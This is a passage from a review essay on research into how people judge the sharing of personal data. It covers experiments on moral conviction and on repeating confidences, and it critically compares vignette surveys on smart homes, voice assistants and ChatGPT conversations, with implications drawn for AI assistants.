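The −0.10 could easily be chance (p = 0.08). The first experiment was also exploratory, because the team had originally predicted that arguments would work best on people who already held the matching value, and that prediction failed. But the researchers registered their predictions about moral conviction before the next two experiments, and the results matched them.

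Two people can oppose a hiring algorithm equally strongly, one because she thinks it is wrong and the other because he thinks it wastes money. They would get the same score on an acceptability survey but would probably respond differently to a concession. In the last experiment, participants played a bargaining game for money against someone with the opposite view. Those who had read the moral argument gave up slightly less than the control group (d = −0.16), while the practical argument made no detectable difference.

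Anger and disgust are the best candidates for explaining why moral arguments lead people to see an issue in moral terms. Both rose after the moral argument but not after the practical one, while feeling creeped out did not show this pattern. Kodapanakkal and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative, and anger was not correlated with moral conviction in one of the two experiments that measured it.

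The researchers measured conviction right after people read the arguments, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. Participants who had just read that an algorithm was "immoral" may also have partly repeated the word back. This matters for other research too. Some of the moral judgement that a survey records may come from its own wording, such as describing a microphone as "intrusive", or from a newspaper story that respondents read the day before.

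### Finding out and passing on

When people judge a description of a whole technology, it's unclear which part of it they object to. *An Evolutionary Approach to Privacy and Information-Management Psychology* (Klitgaard and Fessler, 2026) used much simpler stories, in which Person A has some "personal medical information", Person B learns it, and in some versions B tells Person C. The researchers chose medical information because Americans commonly regard it as private and because having it doesn't suggest that A did anything wrong.

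In the first study, 425 Americans read that A had told B something voluntarily, that B had overheard it by accident, or that B had listened on purpose. They imagined themselves as A, as B or as an uninvolved observer. Each then saw four endings, in which B told nobody, told someone who knew A, told someone who didn't, or did something the story didn't specify. They rated how uncomfortable, wrong and harmful the event was, and how much it violated privacy.

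Participants judged deliberate listening most harshly, then accidental overhearing, then voluntary disclosure. Passing the information on made the ratings harsher, even when A had told B voluntarily. The increase was smaller when B had listened on purpose, perhaps because those ratings were already near the top of the scale.

Voluntary disclosure is the important case for assistants, since users type or say much of the information an assistant has about them. The participants evidently didn't think that telling someone a fact gives that person permission to repeat it.

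People who imagined being A rated the events 0.31 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than people who imagined being B. Observers' ratings were almost identical to those of people who imagined being A. This is what we'd expect if people were making a moral judgement and not just protecting their own interests. However, ratings differed between the roles only for the open ending, which everyone saw first.

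Participants who see four endings in a row can guess what the researchers are testing, so a second study showed 120 people one ending each. They imagined discussing a medical issue with their spouse on the phone at work while a coworker at a printer happened to overhear through the closed door. Wrongness ratings were more than two points higher when the coworker then told someone else than when the coworker told nobody.

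The ending accounted for 47% of the variation in ratings of wrongness but only 11% of the variation in discomfort. Being overheard is presumably uncomfortable whatever happens next, but the coworker does nothing wrong until he repeats what he heard. Researchers who measured only discomfort would have missed most of the difference in moral judgement.

Ratings of wrongness and discomfort were also somewhat higher when the story didn't say what the coworker did next than when it said he kept quiet. Klitgaard and Fessler suggest that participants assumed the information might spread. Assistant users are often in the same position, because they know a company has their data but not what it does with it.

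The researchers also expected people to mind more when the information reached someone they knew. The first study clearly supported this. In the second, participants rated telling a mutual colleague as worse than telling a friend overseas, but mainly on harm, and the evidence was weak. If the effect is real, an assistant that reveals a diagnosis to the user's manager would seem more harmful than one that reveals it to a distant stranger.

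Intention seems to matter for companies as well as coworkers. *Perceived Privacy Violation* (2019) reports three studies in which consumers felt more negative when a company disclosed their data intentionally. Negative feeling isn't the same as moral condemnation, but the effect is in the same direction as Klitgaard and Fessler's.

These findings are harder to reconcile with the conjoint experiment, where sharing data had a fairly small effect. One possible reason is that participants in the conjoint experiment learned of the sharing in advance, as a feature of a technology that might also help them. The coworker repeated a confidence without asking, and the person he had overheard got nothing in return. An experiment that varied both the warning and the benefit could show which matters more.

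### Data as property

People may also be angry because they think of their data as their own, so passing it on feels like theft. *Data Ownership and Privacy* (Amoyaw, Szilagyi and Nancekivell) tested a related idea on 51 psychology students. The students imagined that a shopping app had stored their device type, the product videos they had watched and their Wi-Fi network's name. On ten-point scales, they rated how much they felt they owned this data, how important it was to keep it private and how helpful it was to them. They then read that the police suspected all of the app's users and had a warrant to search the app, and rated the data again.

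Privacy ratings rose by 0.62 points and ownership ratings by 0.28, while helpfulness ratings barely changed. Students whose privacy ratings rose more also tended to raise their ownership ratings more (r = 0.40). Amoyaw and colleagues conclude that feelings about privacy and ownership probably both stem from the desire for control.

A correlation of 0.40 means that changes in one rating account for only about 16% of the variation in the other. The results are preliminary, and the experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without reading about the police. Contextual integrity could also explain the results, because the police are a new recipient and a warrant is a new transmission principle. Some students weren't bothered, and one wrote that someone who used the app responsibly would have nothing to fear. The study included no question about whether the search was wrong, so it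 can't show whether people feel robbed when others take their data.

*Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* examines companies that profit from personal data after collecting it. Its results challenge theories that equate privacy with secrecy and freedom from being watched. Resentment would fit the property view, since an owner might well resent someone else profiting from her data. But contextual integrity would predict resentment too, because a sale gives the data a new recipient and purpose.

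### Other people's data

The property view is hard to apply to an address book, which belongs to one person but contains other people's phone numbers. Someone who lets an app read it shares those numbers without asking the other people. *Selling Who You Know* (Ruckelshausen, Kamleitner and Mitchell, 2024) studied how people justify this, using neutralisation theory, which explains how people excuse breaking a norm.

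*Selling Who You Know* reports four studies comparing the views of people who share others' data ("offenders") with those of people whose data is shared ("victims"). Victims underestimated how likely offenders were to admit that they had done something morally wrong. This gap appeared across different samples and apps, whether or not the other person was identified. It shrank when people learned how easily they could protect others' data.

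The researchers see this as a sign of moral disagreement. It may also be partly a misunderstanding, with victims expecting excuses from people who privately feel guilty. Either way, some people share their contacts even though they think it is wrong, so the popularity of a contact-sharing feature doesn't show that users approve of it.

In *Keep them out of It!*, an online experiment by Tim Friehe, Leonie Gerhards and Franziska Weber, participants could sell personal data for money. In some versions, the sale could also expose other people's data, and those people might then face personalised prices, where a seller uses data about a customer to decide what to charge. Participants were less willing to sell when there was a 50% or 100% chance of compromising others' data than when there was none.

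This experiment measured willingness to sell, not moral judgement, and participants may have held back out of guilt, sympathy or a wish to look decent. The result still fits the earlier finding that people who moralise data use tend to care about injustice to others, and it goes against the idea that people protect only themselves. It doesn't show whether people would become more careless with others' data if their own were safe, because the comparison was about the danger to others.

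General selfishness may also be a poor predictor of how people make decisions about others' data. *Your data is (not) my data* (2022) reports four studies on social value orientation, a measure of how much weight people give to their own outcomes and to other people's. Its findings suggest that "proself" people, who give more weight to their own outcomes, do not simply decide selfishly about data on others.

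Many people still hand over their contacts, perhaps because a phone's permission request usually takes one tap and doesn't describe what might happen to anyone in the address book, whereas the selling experiment made the danger to others explicit. If so, reminders should help, and the experiment offers some support for this. Prompting participants to think about appropriate behaviour reduced their willingness to sell, although learning what other participants had done increased it on average. According to King's College London's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others' privacy* (2025), Gerhards thinks that features based on norms and transparency could play an important role in future consent systems.

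A user who connects an inbox to an assistant makes a similar choice for everyone who has written to her. These experiments suggest that she might hesitate more if the permission screen mentioned her correspondents. They don't show whether she would refuse, since an assistant that can read her email may be worth much more to her than the payment in an experiment.

### From coworkers to assistants

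Deliberate snooping and repeating what one has learned are the clearest triggers of moral judgement in these experiments, but the evidence for both comes mainly from stories about people. Applying this evidence to an assistant requires deciding who intended what. If an assistant revealed the fertility appointment to the woman's manager, she might see this as an accident, since software has no wish to gossip. She might feel betrayed, as if a secretary had told the manager. Or she might blame the company for releasing an assistant that does such things, which would make the leak seem closer to a deliberate choice.

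Researchers could test this by describing the same leak in each of these ways and asking participants how wrong it was. They would also need to ask who or what participants blamed, because someone who blames only the software might give the same wrongness rating as someone who blames only its maker.

Klitgaard and Fessler suspect that people bring expectations from face-to-face interaction to digital technology. In conversation, listeners forget details and usually repeat only what interests them, whereas a stored message may last indefinitely and be easy to search. If people do carry these expectations over, they will often underestimate how far their data can travel, and may condemn a flow only when they discover it. Klitgaard and Fessler did not test this. The moral-conviction studies described each technology to participants before asking for a judgement, so they provide little evidence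 about the effect of discovery.

The participants were also a narrow group, mostly Americans who take online surveys. Even the sample from 50 countries was about nine-tenths European, and it was too small to compare countries properly. Klitgaard and Fessler expect ideas of privacy to vary considerably between cultures. They predict, for example, that people who depend heavily on their group will share more within it and feel more entitled to know about one another. An assistant that tells a man's relatives about his illness might therefore seem disloyal to some families and considerate to others.

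## Surveys that vary one feature of a data flow at a time

Klitgaard and Fessler's stories involved one kind of information and a few characters, but assistants handle thousands of different data flows. Most of what researchers know about how people judge these flows comes from vignette surveys. The surveys mostly ask people how acceptable a flow is rather than whether it is morally wrong, but they can show which change to a flow turns approval into disapproval.

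The surveys disagree about how much the recipient of the data matters. In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021) concluded that the recipient matters most. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the recipient made no significant difference to how ChatGPT users judged the sharing of their conversations, while safeguards such as consent did. A designer would restrict who gets the data based on the first result, but concentrate on asking permission and removing names based on the second.

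### How the method works

A researcher writes a scenario with blanks for the device, the information, the recipient and the condition, and lists several entries for each blank. Respondents rate how acceptable the resulting flows are, usually on a five-point scale. For example, half of them, picked at random, might read that a sleep monitor sends its data to the owner's doctor, while the other half read that it sends the data to the manufacturer. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so the difference between their average ratings estimates the effect of changing the recipient.

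The blanks often correspond to the five parameters of contextual integrity, and researchers treat broad agreement among respondents as evidence of an information norm. But an average doesn't prove agreement, because a score in the middle of the scale could mean that nobody cares or that half the respondents approve and half object.

Eight devices, nine types of information, eight recipients and 13 conditions combine to make 7,488 scenarios. That is too many for one person to rate, so each respondent rates a small share and the researchers pool the answers.

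To save time, surveys often show several versions of a data flow in one list. Someone who sees "doctor" and "Internet service provider" in the same list can compare them, and may guess that the researcher expects different answers. Features that vary within a list will therefore probably seem to matter more than features that stay fixed for each respondent.

### Consent in the smart home

For *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018), Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues started with those 7,488 combinations and dropped the implausible ones, such as a refrigerator that reports its owner's heart rate. That left 3,840 flows. They recruited 2,000 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks, and kept the 1,731 who passed an attention check. Each person rated about 80 flows, all involving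 the same device and type of information. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800.

Scores ran from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable), and most flows scored below zero. The table shows how the average score for a condition varied with the recipient.

| Condition | Lowest to highest average score |
|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
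| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
| The recipient uses the information for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

Consent was the only condition that produced a positive score for every recipient. Even intelligence agencies scored 0.58 when the owner had agreed. The condition "if its privacy policy permits it" raised scores compared with no condition, but they stayed negative for nearly every recipient. Most respondents evidently didn't regard a privacy policy as a form of consent, although many companies obtain consent that way. One respondent pointed out in an optional comment that a customer can "consent" by ticking a box for a policy he hasn't read, and had second thoughts about approving of that.

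Adding consent, an emergency or notification significantly changed the score in at least 85% of comparisons, while adding anonymity did so in fewer than 10%. People may still care about anonymity, because the survey could easily have missed a modest improvement. Each question had only about 37 answers, and the researchers set a very strict threshold for significance (p < 0.00008) because they ran hundreds of tests.

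The device and the type of information seemed to matter less than the recipient and the condition. Average scores for pairs of device and information ranged only from −0.87 to −0.23. But each respondent saw just one such pair, whereas the recipients and conditions appeared in lists, so the format may account for some of this difference. People may also consider what a device is for, since a refrigerator that reported eating habits scored −0.35, while every other device that did so scored between −0.73 and −0.53.

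### The odds for smart speakers

Abdi and colleagues applied the method to voice assistants and analysed answers from 1,738 people on the survey site Prolific, about half of whom used an assistant. The survey had 120 scenarios about 15 types of data, from weather requests to bank details, and each scenario listed several recipients or conditions. In one, the respondent orders a ride by voice and the assistant passes her home address to the ride company's skill so the driver can find her. She rates this first without conditions, then with conditions such as being notified or being able to review or delete the data.

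Respondents made 292,478 ratings. To find out which features mattered, Abdi and colleagues dropped the neutral ratings, sorted the rest into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and fitted a logistic regression. Other researchers have since used the ratings to test AI models' privacy judgements.

This kind of model works with odds. If 80 people accept a flow and 20 reject it, the odds of acceptance are 80 to 20, or 4. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, here about 1.39. The model treats the log-odds of acceptance as a sum:

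log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + recipient + condition + type of data + personal traits

Here p is the probability that someone who takes a side calls the flow acceptable. Each feature has a reference option with a coefficient of zero, and the coefficient of any other option is its distance from that reference in log-odds. For companies and agencies, the reference recipient was law enforcement. A skill that needs the data to do its job (a "relevant" skill) had a coefficient of 0.304, and an advertising agency had −1.765, a difference of 2.069. The odds of acceptance are therefore exp(2.069), or about 7.9, times as high for the relevant skill as for the advertising agency.

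| Change to the flow | Calculation | Odds of acceptance multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| A relevant skill gets the data instead of an advertising agency | exp(0.304 + 1.765) | 7.9 |
| A relevant skill gets it instead of an irrelevant one | exp(0.304 + 1.308) | 5.0 |
| The user's partner gets it instead of a visitor | exp(3.250) | 26 |
| The user can review or delete the data, instead of a stated purpose alone | exp(2.337) | 10 |
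| The data is about weather instead of banking | exp(1.392) | 4.0 |

The partner and visitor come from a separate model for recipients who are people. The other rows are for companies and agencies.

When neutral answers are excluded, respondents accepted about 14% of flows to advertising agencies, which is odds of 0.16. An odds ratio of 7.9 means that switching the recipient of a typical flow from an advertising agency to a relevant skill would raise those odds to 1.3, or about 57% acceptance. About four times as many people would therefore accept the flow, rather than 7.9 times as many.

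The comparison between skills is the most useful for designers. Both recipients are outside developers the user has probably never heard of, but only the email skill has an obvious reason to receive email. That difference alone multiplies the odds by five. Respondents apparently cared less about whether a company was a "third party" than about whether it needed the data to do what the user had asked.

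This also complicates the claim that the recipient matters most. Except in the scenarios with no purpose, each company or agency was paired with its own purpose. For example, the ride company received an address so it could send a driver, and the police received camera recordings so they could investigate a crime. The model therefore can't fully separate the effect of who gets the data from the effect of why they want it. That may explain why law enforcement did as well as the company that runs the assistant, with an odds ratio of almost exactly 1. People might have answered differently if no reason had been stated for giving police the recordings.

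Abdi and colleagues rank the features by how much each improved the model's fit as the software added them one at a time. For companies and agencies, the recipient improved the fit by 17,256 on a chi-square measure, the condition by 13,532 and the type of data by 3,589. The recipient's lead over the condition is modest, and the order reverses when the two are compared by odds ratios. The odds of acceptance differ by a factor of 10 between the most and least popular conditions, and by 7.9 between the most and least popular recipients. When the recipients were people, the recipient had a firmer lead over the condition. The odds were 26 times as high for a partner as for a visitor, while a stated purpose raised them by only about half. The type of data was a close second to the recipient in that group.

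Personal traits mattered much less. Older people and those more worried about data collection accepted fewer flows. People who didn't use a voice assistant were more accepting than those who did, whereas Apthorpe and colleagues found the reverse for smart-home devices. The difference was small in both surveys, so neither survey is evidence that owners' norms are very different from everyone else's.

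### Why a purpose alone scored worse than nothing

A flow with a stated purpose and no condition was less acceptable than a flow with neither, which looks absurd. Relative to a flow with both a purpose and the right to review or delete, the coefficient was −2.337 for the flow with only a purpose and −1.193 for the flow with neither, so leaving out the purpose roughly tripled the odds of acceptance (exp(1.144) is about 3.1).

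Some purposes may bother people more than hearing no purpose at all, such as an agency wanting their shopping history for advertising. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because stating a purpose helped when the recipients were people, and for companies a purpose combined with any of the safeguards did much better than no purpose.

The survey's layout is a better explanation. "No condition" appeared in the same list as five safeguards: notification, anonymity, confidentiality, limited storage, and the right to review or delete. Next to those, it reads as a company refusing to offer any of them. The flows that stated neither a purpose nor a condition appeared in a separate scenario that listed recipients instead. Respondents saw no safeguards there and may have assumed that some ordinary protection applied.

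If this is right, the tenfold estimate for the effect of being able to review or delete data is too high, because part of it comes from the contrast with "no condition". Comparing the same safeguard with the flows that had neither gives exp(1.193), or about 3.3. That comparison is also imperfect, because the purpose changes too, but it suggests that the true effect could be much smaller than tenfold.

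Apthorpe and colleagues anticipated this problem and always asked about unconditional flows before showing respondents any conditions. Only advertising and indefinite storage scored worse on average than no condition. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly. A survey could easily do so by showing each respondent a single condition and checking whether a bare purpose still scores worst.

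### Owners and bystanders

Both surveys asked about data on the user or owner. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked 761 Americans about data on bystanders. Each participant imagined being either the owner of a smart camera, speaker or door lock, or someone else in the home: a housemate, an overnight guest, an Airbnb guest or a domestic worker. Participants gave 33,674 ratings of flows that varied in recipient, purpose and data format.

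Recipients and purposes mattered most here as well. Compared with sharing a bystander's data with the device's owner, the odds of a higher rating were 59% lower for a government entity or the manufacturer's employees, 77% lower for employees of another company, and 82% lower for the owner's contacts, such as friends, family and neighbours. Respondents in the earlier surveys rated sharing with family very highly, but that was the data subject's family. A guest has no relationship with the host's relatives, and might be more embarrassed by what they learn than by what a stranger at a company learns.

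Participants rated investigating a crime as the most acceptable purpose, followed by keeping people in the home safe. They found personalised recommendations and monitoring someone's work far less acceptable. Ratings also depended on the combination of recipient and purpose, so a recipient with a low average score could still be quite acceptable for a purpose that fit its role. Participants generally opposed sharing with the government, except to investigate a crime, and with the manufacturer's employees, except to fix the device.

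Overall, ratings did not differ significantly between people who played the owner and those who played the bystander. The two groups did disagree on some specific points, which matters because owners choose the settings and guests have to live with them. In a separate question, 44% of "owners" thought it acceptable for device owners to share bystanders' data, compared with 25% of "bystanders". "Owners" were also twice as likely to say that bystanders need no privacy controls (12% against 6%).

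The participants were also imagining their role, and only 47 of them had ever been a domestic worker in a smart home. Someone who actually depends on an employer for her income might answer differently. Frik and colleagues suggest that people who depend on a host or employer may feel obliged to accept the sharing of their data.

More surprisingly, whether the owner had told the bystander about the device made no significant difference in Frik's survey. Apthorpe and colleagues had found that notification helped considerably, but the two surveys presented it differently. Apthorpe's respondents saw notification in a list with other conditions, while each of Frik's participants read about only one level of disclosure throughout. Telling someone about a camera also isn't the same as asking permission. A cleaner who learns that her employer has a camera in the kitchen may feel better informed without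 thinking that the recordings should be shared.

### Conversations with ChatGPT

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each read 30 short paragraphs in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate and how concerning the sharing was. The paragraphs randomly varied seven features: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which conversations the recipient received, whether the user had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymised, and whether a system had removed personally identifying information.

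Respondents disliked nearly all the data flows. The average rating was 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Neither rating differed significantly by recipient, whether that was a hospital, a big technology company, an insurer, a government agency, a charity or university researchers. The purpose of the sharing, which ranged from studying the risks of AI to personalising advertising, made no significant difference either.

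Safeguards had small but detectable effects. Appropriateness was 4.2 points lower when users weren't told about the data collection than when they were asked for consent in advance. It was 2.0 points lower when identifying information remained in the conversations, and 1.4 points lower when they weren't anonymised. (The last result is the weakest. The paper reports p < .001, but the test statistic implies about .02, and some other entries in the same table look misprinted.) Together, the three safeguards raised appropriateness by less than eight points out of 100. Even with all three in place, the model's estimate for a hospital was about 41, still on the inappropriate side of neutral.

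Respondents also sorted 14 kinds of personal information by sensitivity, and about 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. That made these conversations about as sensitive as browsing history, more sensitive than email and social media posts, and less sensitive than texts and phone calls. Yet 47% said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% personal finances and 27% mental health.

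Tran and colleagues describe this as a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour. Contextual integrity suggests a less puzzling reading. People also tell their doctors sensitive things and would be horrified if the doctor passed them on. Asking a chatbot about a rash doesn't imply any view about whether insurers should see the question. But this reading doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private. Some people may be more trusting. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?*, surveyed Chinese users about medical consultations with chatbots. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which draws on their data from 846 adults, many disclosed personal information despite their concerns, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential.

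Respondents next rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to give a chatbot access to the kinds of data an agentic assistant would need, first in exchange for more personalised answers and then for a premium subscription worth $200 a month.

| Access to | For personalised answers | For a $200-a-month subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
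| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Only chatbot history, which the provider already has, scored above 50. Tran and colleagues conclude that $200 isn't enough to buy unrestricted access for an agent. The average scores fit that conclusion, but a $200 subscription isn't the same as $200 in cash. Most of these respondents used the free version of ChatGPT, so many may not have wanted the subscription. The question also didn't describe an agent doing anything useful with the email, such as finding a lost booking or answering a tedious message.

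The paper overstates its result when it says that respondents "uniformly" rejected such offers. Answers about sharing email in exchange for a subscription averaged about 25, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so a minority must have been fairly willing. People who refuse access in the abstract may also grant it when a particular task requires it, as Matt Robb did when he let Muse sell his keyboard.

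### Recipient or safeguards?

Sample size alone doesn't explain the apparent conflict between Abdi and Tran. With only 300 respondents, Tran could have missed a small effect of the recipient, but not a large one. Tran's respondents rated sharing with a big technology company 1.3 points *more* appropriate than sharing with a hospital, with a margin of error of about two points. A difference as large as the one Abdi found between relevant skills and advertising agencies would have been obvious.

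Safeguards also mattered little to Tran's respondents. The most effective one, asking for consent in advance, moved the average by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Abdi found large effects of both recipients and safeguards, while Tran found tiny effects of safeguards and none of recipients. Explaining this difference therefore means explaining why almost nothing moved Tran's respondents.

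| | Abdi and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,738 people, half of them assistant users | 300 American ChatGPT users |
| Data | One item, such as an address or a playlist | Whole conversations, sometimes all of them |
| Recipients | Partners, friends, relevant and irrelevant skills, the provider, advertisers, police | Companies, agencies, researchers and charities |
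| Purpose | Matched to the recipient | Random |
| Format | Lists of recipients or conditions | Paragraphs with seven features |

Part of the answer is that the two surveys asked about different recipients. Abdi's list ran from the user's partner to an advertising agency, and included skills that needed the data to do what the user had asked. Every recipient in Tran's survey was an outside organisation that got the conversations for a project of its own. The survey didn't ask about the user's partner, her doctor, or an app she had asked to do something. A user may see little difference between a hospital that obtains her chats to train an AI model and a technology company that does the same.

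Chinese users of home assistants seem to think similarly. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 412 people how risky various data flows were. Perceived risk rose significantly when data went beyond the assistant's provider to other companies, whatever the type of data. If most of the damage happens when data leaves the provider, a survey that compares only outside recipients won't find much difference between them.

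The opposite case is a set of recipients who all have a good reason to know. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports how comfortable 80 older adults were with an AI care assistant using their data or sharing it. On a seven-point scale, they averaged 5.50 for use by the assistant, 5.28 for sharing with clinicians and 5.05 for sharing with care partners. The recipient had a significant effect, but a smaller one than the type of data. (The questions about the assistant and about the people came on different days, which might explain some of this.)

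Tran and colleagues paired recipients and purposes at random, including charities fighting terrorism and hospitals personalising advertising. This probably also hid how people's reactions to a recipient depend on the purpose. If people accept a hospital assessing mental health and reject an insurer doing so, but feel the reverse about some other purpose, the differences can cancel out in the average. Frik's results show that such interactions exist. Tran and colleagues tested whether general privacy attitudes changed the effects of consent and location, but their published models don't include combinations of recipient and purpose.

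The wording may have favoured safeguards, because consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information each had their own sentence at the end of the paragraph, while the recipient, location and purpose shared the opening sentence. Some paragraphs must also have been confusing, because in about a quarter of them someone had anonymised the conversations without removing the information that identified the user. Respondents could easily have tired and stopped reading closely by the twentieth paragraph, which would shrink every effect.

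The two surveys also described consent differently. In Apthorpe's, data flowed only if the owner "has given consent". In Tran's paragraphs, someone had asked the user for consent, but the text didn't say that she agreed. A respondent who would have refused may have assumed that the refusal was ignored. This could explain why consent made flows to every recipient acceptable in Apthorpe's survey but barely helped in Tran's.

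The evidence on anonymisation fits the idea that survey format matters. In Abdi's survey, adding anonymisation to a stated purpose multiplied the odds of acceptance by almost ten, but the baseline was the suspicious-looking "no condition" in the same list. Anonymisation did little in the other surveys. It rarely passed Apthorpe's strict test, and it was worth only 1.4 points to Tran's respondents. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave limited reassurance when data went to third parties. In their interviews, people doubted that companies would anonymise the data, and didn't trust recipients they knew nothing about. A safeguard only helps if people believe in it, which depends partly on who receives the data, so the recipient and the safeguard aren't really competing factors.

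Abdi's result seems the better guide for assistants, as long as recipients are distinguished by whether they have a reason to have the data. Tran's result is a useful warning that when a company shares people's conversations with outsiders for purposes those people never asked for, a worthy recipient and a few safeguards do little to make it acceptable. A better test would use chatbot conversations, include recipients such as the user's doctor and a relevant app, and show each person only one version.

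### What a rating leaves out

Dropping neutral answers, as Abdi and colleagues did, can produce a difference in measured acceptance even when the number of people who accept a flow stays the same. Suppose that 20 people in 100 accept a flow, 40 are neutral and 40 reject it. Without the neutral answers, the odds of acceptance are 20 to 40, or 0.5. If a safeguard then moves 20 of the objectors to neutral, the odds double to 1, although nobody new accepts the flow. Frik and colleagues avoided this problem with a model that uses all five points of the scale.

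A neutral answer may be the right one. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) points out that norms don't cover every flow, so in contextual integrity the appropriateness of some flows is indeterminate. A respondent who has never thought about whether a thermostat should share its history with a music skill might choose "neutral" because no norm exists. Others in the same position will pick a side because the survey asked them to, and their answers will look like evidence of a norm.

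The scenarios also tell respondents things that users rarely know, such as that an app is about to pass on an address, who will receive it and on what terms. Ratings show how people judge a flow once it has been explained to them, so they can't predict how many would notice the flow or do anything about it. People may also be stricter in a survey, where they lose nothing by objecting, than when they want a ride home.

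The respondents came from online panels and aren't typical of the public. Apthorpe's were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and Tran's included too many men, Democrats and graduates. People who regularly answer surveys for a few dollars may also be unusually relaxed about giving out information, or unusually alert to how companies use it, and we can't tell which from these surveys.

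Averages also predict individuals' judgments poorly. Abdi's full model, which included personal traits, correctly classified 73% of ratings for companies and agencies, compared with about 65% for always guessing "unacceptable". Abdi and colleagues accept that the model isn't accurate enough to decide whether to allow a particular flow, and suggest using only the broadest patterns as default settings. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) argues that general norms alone aren't enough for agents that make privacy decisions for particular users.

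The largest gap in the four surveys is that none asked respondents whether a flow was immoral. People can find a flow unacceptable without thinking it wrong. Respondents who rejected advertising, for example, may have thought it exploitative or just found advertisements irritating.

Asking about "you" makes it harder to tell moral judgments from personal preferences. Abdi, Frik and Tran all asked people to imagine their own data or their own home, and Frik and colleagues acknowledge that this can draw out personal preferences instead of shared norms. Apthorpe asked about a device and "its owner", which is closer to asking what is right for anyone. A survey could separate the two by describing the same flow twice, once with the respondent's data and once with a stranger's, and asking each time whether it would be wrong even if it caused no harm. Respondents who objected only when the data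 was their own would be stating a preference.

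## Interviews and audits on recommendations, inference and memory

Most of the flows in those surveys pass existing information to someone new. But a social network can also guess from a user's posts that he is depressed, and an assistant can bring up in March what a user told it in January. The user discloses nothing new in either case, so he has no obvious moment to refuse.

### Liking the recommendation, disliking the data collection

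In autumn 2019, pollsters surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States about personalised services and the data those services use. The table shows how many found each practice acceptable.

| Practice | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised film and music recommendations | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Recording which videos people watch | 44% | 52% | 62% |
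| Personalised shopping recommendations | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Recording what people buy | 44% | 47% | 51% |

Between 64% and 75% of respondents in each country rated personalised services, on average, as more acceptable than the use of either their personal details or their behavioural data. Film recommendations, however, are hard to personalise without knowing what someone has watched.

Respondents may not have realised that the services need the data, although they had just read about the connection in the question about services. It asked how acceptable it was for websites to "collect and use data about you" to personalise them. Respondents may also value both privacy and good recommendations without having decided which matters more.

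The wording of the questions suggests another explanation. The question about services named a use that people might want, such as music recommendations. The question about personal details, such as age or sexual orientation, was about personalised advertising, and the question about behavioural data gave no purpose. Someone can consistently let a company record her viewing for film recommendations but not for any purpose it chooses. Respondents also distinguished between services. 61% of Germans and Britons and 51% of Americans found personalised political advertising unacceptable.

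Interviews suggest that people care about who benefits from a recommendation. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 people recruited on Reddit. Most found recommendations useful and convenient. A few resented the advertising and what they saw as the sale of their data, and one said that companies personalise things "just for their benefit". Another trusted Netflix more than services funded by advertising, reasoning that a company that sells subscriptions wants its customers to enjoy what they watch. Some had stopped worrying, including one who knew that Netflix was tracking them but reasoned that with millions of users it couldn't be that bad.

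People who answered a 2020 European Commission consultation on the EU's planned platform law were angrier. The consultation drew 2,863 responses, and Ruohonen (2023), in *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*, analysed the answers about recommender systems. People called the recommendations creepy, frightening and manipulative. Ruohonen counted 583 answers saying that platforms gave too little information about why they recommended something, and 58 saying that the information was at least partly sufficient. However, one of the two questions asked about this directly, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such feelings are.

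Many companies that responded to the consultation thought, by contrast, that consumers were interested in personalisation. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users of Chinese platforms for services such as restaurants and travel, and 10 practitioners who worked on the recommendations. The practitioners had tried to protect privacy, but the users considered their efforts insufficient. The 2019 poll has results that support each side.

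### Guesses about sensitive matters

One of Ghori's participants thought Facebook had inferred that they were depressed, and went back through their own posts to find out why. Because the participant didn't know what the inference was based on, it was harder to dispute than a rumour, which a person can deny to whoever is spreading it.

A system may need very little data to make such a guess. In *Don't let Google know I'm lonely*, Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2015) ran series of searches on Google and Bing about topics such as cancer, bankruptcy and sexual orientation. At intervals they repeated a vague "probe" search and checked whether the advertisements next to it had changed. Since the probe stayed the same, a shift towards the sensitive topic suggested that the search engine had detected that topic. They could see such a shift after three or four searches on average. The study is over a decade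 old, and it tested the search engines without examining how users felt.

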